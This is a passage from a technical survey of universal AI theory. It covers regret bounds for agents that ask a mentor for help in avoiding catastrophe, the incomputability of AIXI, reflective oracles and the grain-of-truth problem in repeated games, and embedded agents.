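A guarantee of safety leads to one about reward, even though an agent can be safe and earn nothing. The algorithm never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for every way of assigning them that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore define catastrophe as drifting away from the states the mentor would visit. An agent that avoids this stays close to the mentor's path and so earns nearly the same reward. The regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum over steps.

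This rate is slow if states have many dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret and the query rate fall to 1% after $100^{2n+2}$ steps, which is 100 million steps for $n=1$ and $10^{44}$ for $n=10$. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover the space, and note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs where every error is recoverable. Irreversible actions therefore need not make the exponent worse when the agent has a mentor.

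The table compares the five results. The rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Environments | Standard of comparison | Queries | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable | The mentor, from Mentee's present situation, in the limit | Probability goes to 0, no rate | Fatal actions on steps where Mentee acts for itself |
| Pessimistic agent | Countable class | The mentor, from the agent's present situation, in the limit | Probability goes to 0, no rate | Events that have happened before or that the mentor completes |
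| Delegative reinforcement learning | Finitely many finite MDPs | The optimum, from the start: regret $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | Traps under a hypothesis that the agent has discarded |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Inputs in $n$ dimensions | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe: regret $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | Reward, and any danger the mentor runs into |
| Asking for help in MDPs | MDPs with states in $n$ dimensions | The mentor, from the start: regret $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | The mentor's own mistakes, and misjudged similarity between states |

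### What the mentor has to know

None of this overturns the original counterexample. If the mentor behaves the same way in both versions of Heaven and Hell, the agent and mentor together amount to a single policy that doesn't depend on the environment, so no rule about when to ask can keep regret low in both. The theorems that compare the agent with its mentor still hold, but they guarantee little because the mentor loses just as much. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because the mentor is not sane in both environments.

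The mentor must therefore have the knowledge that the agent lacks. Kosoy considers this a mild assumption, because for any task that a person can accomplish, someone already has the knowledge. It is difficult to pass on to the algorithm because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which is a good reason to let the agent ask. This argument is convincing for surgery or driving, but less so for tasks that nobody has mastered. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

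A bad mentor can be worse than none. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests Thompson sampling agents that learn from an expert's data. If the data come mostly from randomly chosen wrong actions, the agents in the worst case do no better than without the expert. But if the data come mostly from the action that would be best in a different world, the agents come to believe they are in that world, and their regret can rise above that of agents without an expert. In an environment with traps, such a belief could lead an agent into one. Kosoy's agent would be especially vulnerable because it treats whatever the mentor does as safe.

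New situations are a problem even with an honest and competent mentor. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar to it, but the mentor may not know the situation any better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter offer a partial answer. They think mentors may avoid many very dangerous sequences of actions just because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. They therefore prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes the agent's plans. But the mentor's habits protect the agent only while they suit the situation. A pilot who would never enter a steep dive may not know how to get out of one the agent has started. Kosoy excludes such cases by requiring sanity in every state. They are less likely under the result of Plaut and colleagues, in which the agent stays close to the states the mentor would have reached alone.

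The theorems also differ in how far the agent can surpass its mentor. Mentee and the pessimistic agent sometimes do better than the mentor, but they are only guaranteed to match it. The agent in the 2025 paper doesn't use rewards at all, so it cannot discover that a different action would yield more reward. Only Kosoy's agent is guaranteed to approach the optimum, and this requires a mentor who sometimes acts optimally and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. In 2020, Cohen, Catt and Hutter knew of no guarantee for all computable environments that was stronger than matching a mentor, except for agents bound to destroy or incapacitate themselves.

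Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure similarity between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, comparing spots by size alone would wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots as similar. The algorithm also has to observe the full state and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues propose relaxing these assumptions and giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so that it needn't cover the whole space with queries. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from harmful but survivable errors, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning.

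## What guarantees remain for agents that are computable or part of their environment?

AIXI, Inq and Mentee cannot run on any computer, and the theorems about them assume the agent is separate from its environment. A real agent is a program on a physical machine, and its environment may contain other agents that try to predict it. Both facts weaken the guarantees.

### An environment built against the program

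Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy that a program can compute. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* defines an environment $\mu$ with two actions that runs the same program on the history so far and pays the agent for doing the opposite:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \neq \pi(h_{<t}),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The program for $\mu$ is only slightly longer than the program for $\pi$, so $\mu$ is computable too. The policy $\pi$ gets reward 0 at every step in $\mu$, while an agent that always takes the other action gets 1. The gap in value is 1 at every step under any discount function, and regret after $m$ steps is $m$. So no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

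The policy fails because $\mu$ can compute the policy's actions in advance, accounting for everything the policy will have learned by then. There is no trap in $\mu$, since the policy could start earning full reward at any step by taking the other action.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether random choices could help, but thought it unlikely that a computable stochastic policy would succeed. A small change to $\mu$ supports their doubt. Suppose a program can calculate the policy's action probabilities to any accuracy after every history. The environment can then estimate them to within 0.01 and give a reward of 1 for the action with the lower estimate. The policy takes that action with probability at most 0.51, so its value is at most 0.51, while the optimal value is 1. A policy that chooses by tossing a coin has value 0.5.

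Their second reply is that $\mu$ is a strange environment, about as complex as the policy and built only to defeat it. The world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way, so a computable policy might still succeed in some very large class that excludes such environments. Their burst policy follows the first environment on a list that agrees with the history. Given a source of random numbers, this policy is computable if a program can list the whole class and run every environment on the list. A program can do this for finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, but not for all computable environments, because no program can list exactly those programs that always produce a next percept.

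This reply is convincing for an agent that studies the weather or a machine. It is weaker if the environment contains other learning agents, which may be able to predict the agent's actions and have a reason to do so. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this could lead to an endless arms race in complexity.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar environment to prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal computer defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. There would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would have some positive prior weight, say $2^{-20}$. AIXI would get reward 0 at every step in it. As in Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring, AIXI's estimate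 of its own value would go to zero, while the environment's weight would never fall below $2^{-20}$. AIXI would therefore always value deviating at about a millionth or more. Once its estimate of its own value fell below that, AIXI would deviate from its own actions, which is a contradiction.

Some incomputable functions can still be approximated. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by running it, answering "no" at first and changing the answer to "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks functions by how far they are from being computable, and limit-computable functions are on the highest level that an ordinary program can approximate in this way. Leike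 and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

AIXI as Hutter defined it has two features that make it harder to approximate. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value, and a program can compute both values with increasing precision without ever determining that they are equal. Accepting any policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum removes this difficulty.

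The second feature is that Hutter's formula for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives reward 1, after which the percepts stop, and another gives 0.01 and then zeros forever. The formula assigns the first action a value of zero, so AIXI takes the second. Applying the formula requires knowing which programs will produce percepts forever, which is harder to determine than whether a program will produce the next one. Leike and Hutter also consider a recursive formula that counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not more percepts follow.

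| Definition of value | Exactly optimal AIXI | AIXI within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original, infinite lifetime | Not limit-computable on some universal computers | Not limit-computable on some universal computers, for some $\varepsilon$ |
| Original, fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Recursive, infinite lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |

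The difficulty comes mainly from learning the environment. A program can find actions within $\varepsilon$ of optimal if the environment is known and always produces a next percept, and the discount function is computable.

Bayes-optimality can thus be achieved in the limit, up to a small error, though it still depends fully on the prior. The guarantee does not hold for a program that has to act after a finite amount of computation. If an engineer runs the approximation for a billion steps and then takes the action it currently ranks highest, the result is an ordinary computable policy, and there is an environment in which it never gets any reward.

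### Two agents that model each other

Because AIXI is incomputable, it also cannot be part of any computable environment. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the class of environments that the first one considers, and theorems that assume the true environment is in that class do not apply. Enlarging the class does not obviously help, since an agent that plans over a larger class is usually harder to compute and may fall outside that class as well.

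In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs over that class. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied Bayes-optimal players who know the rules of the repeated game they are playing. If every player gives positive prior weight to the policies the others actually follow, their play comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

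*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes the other's policy belongs to a class of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This policy is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the Bayes-optimal policy is no longer in the class.

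Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem. If player 2 learns that player 1 might follow this policy, player 2's beliefs change, and so may its best response. That response may be missing from player 1's class, and adding it changes player 1's best response. Having the players simply simulate each other does not work either, because each simulation contains another and neither finishes.

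### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the problem. An oracle is an imagined device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may use random numbers and may consult the same oracle, even about $T$ itself.

A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference by randomizing some of its answers. Suppose a program $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query. When a program might never produce an output, its output probabilities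 sum to less than 1, and the oracle assigns the remainder to the possible outputs.

Now take the class of all environments that a program with this oracle can generate. The class contains every computable environment, and the Bayes mixture over the class is itself in the class. An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

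$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore needs nothing beyond the oracle, and worlds that contain several such agents are in the class.

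Leike and colleagues also proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm gives provisional answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs involved for $k$ steps, and checks for contradictions. It then increases $k$, changing earlier answers if it cannot extend them. Each answer converges. With this oracle, the agents are also limit-computable.

An environment can still try to defeat such an agent by querying the oracle for the action the agent is less likely to take and rewarding that action. But if the agent takes both actions with probability exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and each action then earns an average reward of 1/2. No policy can do better, so the agent is optimal. The environment that defeats a computable stochastic policy can break the tie in a fixed way, which an environment relying on the oracle cannot do.

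### What learning agents achieve in games

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. If the players know the rules of a computable repeated game and have suitable priors over the policies in the class, their play eventually comes close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

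In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that very short-sighted Bayesian players end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. They find this kind of result surprising because a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomise.

Bayesian players can fail if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 one third, although each could win every round by responding correctly to the other. Both have a grain of truth, but their dogmatic priors make them expect hell if they deviate, so neither changes its policy. If player 2 knew the rules, it would know that tossing a coin wins half of the rounds on average against any opponent, so no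 belief about its opponent could make it accept winning only a third.

If all players in an unknown game use Thompson sampling over the class of environments with a reflective oracle, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response goes to 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. Thompson sampling therefore remains asymptotically optimal in mean in environments that contain equally powerful agents. Wyeth and colleagues require that the prior weights sum to 1 and that a program with the oracle can calculate them to any accuracy, which excludes AIXI's usual weights.

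The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome for the players as a group. Leike notes that two Thompson sampling agents may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since defecting forever is also a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and chance.

Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no rich class could have a grain of truth. Nachbar assumes, roughly, that for every stochastic policy in the class there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the stochastic policy takes with substantial probability. The class with the reflective oracle does not have this property. Foster and Young add a small random real number to each reward. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players do not randomise, and they cannot both predict each other and play their best responses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that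 their class is countable, so it excludes such arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can affect beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This resolves the contradiction, but it means the theorem depends heavily on exact ties.

The players must also share one oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different answers to the same question when a program might never halt, so players with different oracles may not include each other in their model classes. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in general, but more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, or perhaps for members of a common culture. For Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions, their construction provides the grain of truth that the original theorem assumed.

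### One distribution over actions and percepts

AIXI predicts percepts but treats its own actions as inputs from outside. An agent that is part of the world could instead use one distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program produced both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this idea under the name joint AIXI. Joint AIXI models the combined sequence with Solomonoff's universal mixture and plans using the mixture's probabilities for the next percept after each possible action.

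In this model, the agent's own actions are evidence about the world. Suppose there are two equally probable hypotheses. Under the first, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and always gets reward 1. Under the second, it takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and always gets reward 0. The action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI would expect a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from action 1 and 0.1 from action 2, because taking action 1 makes the first hypothesis more probable.

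Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in a trivial environment that always returns the agent's last action as the next percept. For some action sequences, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts goes to zero. AIXI's mixture always assigns that sequence at least a fixed positive probability, because it gives the environment positive weight. The fast convergence of AIXI's predictions therefore does not hold for joint AIXI in this environment.

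Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1, partly fixes this problem. After rescaling, the probability of the correct percept goes to 1 in every deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

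The negative result is limited because its proof uses action sequences that are incomputable and chosen adversarially. Wyeth and Hutter consider such sequences because joint AIXI's actions do not come from any program in its mixture, which makes them hard to characterize in advance. Joint AIXI may never produce a harmful sequence itself, and nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The positive result is also limited because it only covers predictions along one sequence of actions, so an agent can predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still never try a better one.

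Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and includes its own actions in its model class. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

### When other agents are similar

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. If an agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

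Such an agent can reason that similar agents behave similarly. Suppose two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that believes the other will make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9 expects

$$0.9 \cdot 0.7 = 0.63 \quad\text{from cooperating and}\quad 0.9 \cdot 0.3 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.37 \quad\text{from defecting.}$$

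An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always expects 0.3 more from defecting.

Cooperation here is a mistake by the usual standards of optimality, which hold the other player's policy fixed. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 1 instead of 0.7. The paper therefore introduces two other standards. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response given the true similarities between the agents.

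The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions. The subjective standard is easier to meet because it allows an agent to hold false beliefs about actions it never takes, which is also a weakness of Bayes-optimality. The embedded equilibrium is closer to an objective guarantee, but it is the right goal only for someone who accepts that an agent should treat its choice as evidence about what others will do. Critics who count only the consequences an action *causes* would still say that both copies should defect.

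The paper constructs a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor to obtain the grain of truth for a universal class. The predictor can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and the paper presents it as an alternative to reflective oracles. The paper also proves that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

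### Agents smaller than their world

All these universal agents have unlimited memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study an agent that occupies a finite part of a world large enough to simulate any program. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

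They prove that an agent in such a world is suboptimal if it stops learning, but they measure optimality by interactivity rather than reward. An agent's interactivity is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In the version the theorem uses, an agent whose predictor stops changing has zero interactivity by definition. The theorem therefore gives no bound on lost reward.

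Another of their results, that an agent with finitely many internal states cannot produce every sequence of behaviour, does affect reward. Such an agent can fall short of optimality even in a simple environment that was not designed to defeat it. Suppose that a deterministic agent with 1,024 internal states gets reward 1 whenever its action matches the next binary digit of the number $\pi$, and 0 otherwise, and observes nothing else. If it stopped making errors, it would receive the same percept at every step. Its internal state would then repeat within 1,024 steps, and its actions would cycle forever. The digits of $\pi$ never settle into a cycle, so the agent makes infinitely many errors. Under geometric discounting, each error leaves its value at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

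Limited memory also weakens Lattimore and Hutter's suggestion of restricting the class of environments. An environment with 1,024 hidden states can track this agent's internal state and reward only the action the agent does not take. For every deterministic agent with a fixed amount of memory, there is therefore a finite environment in which it never gets any reward.
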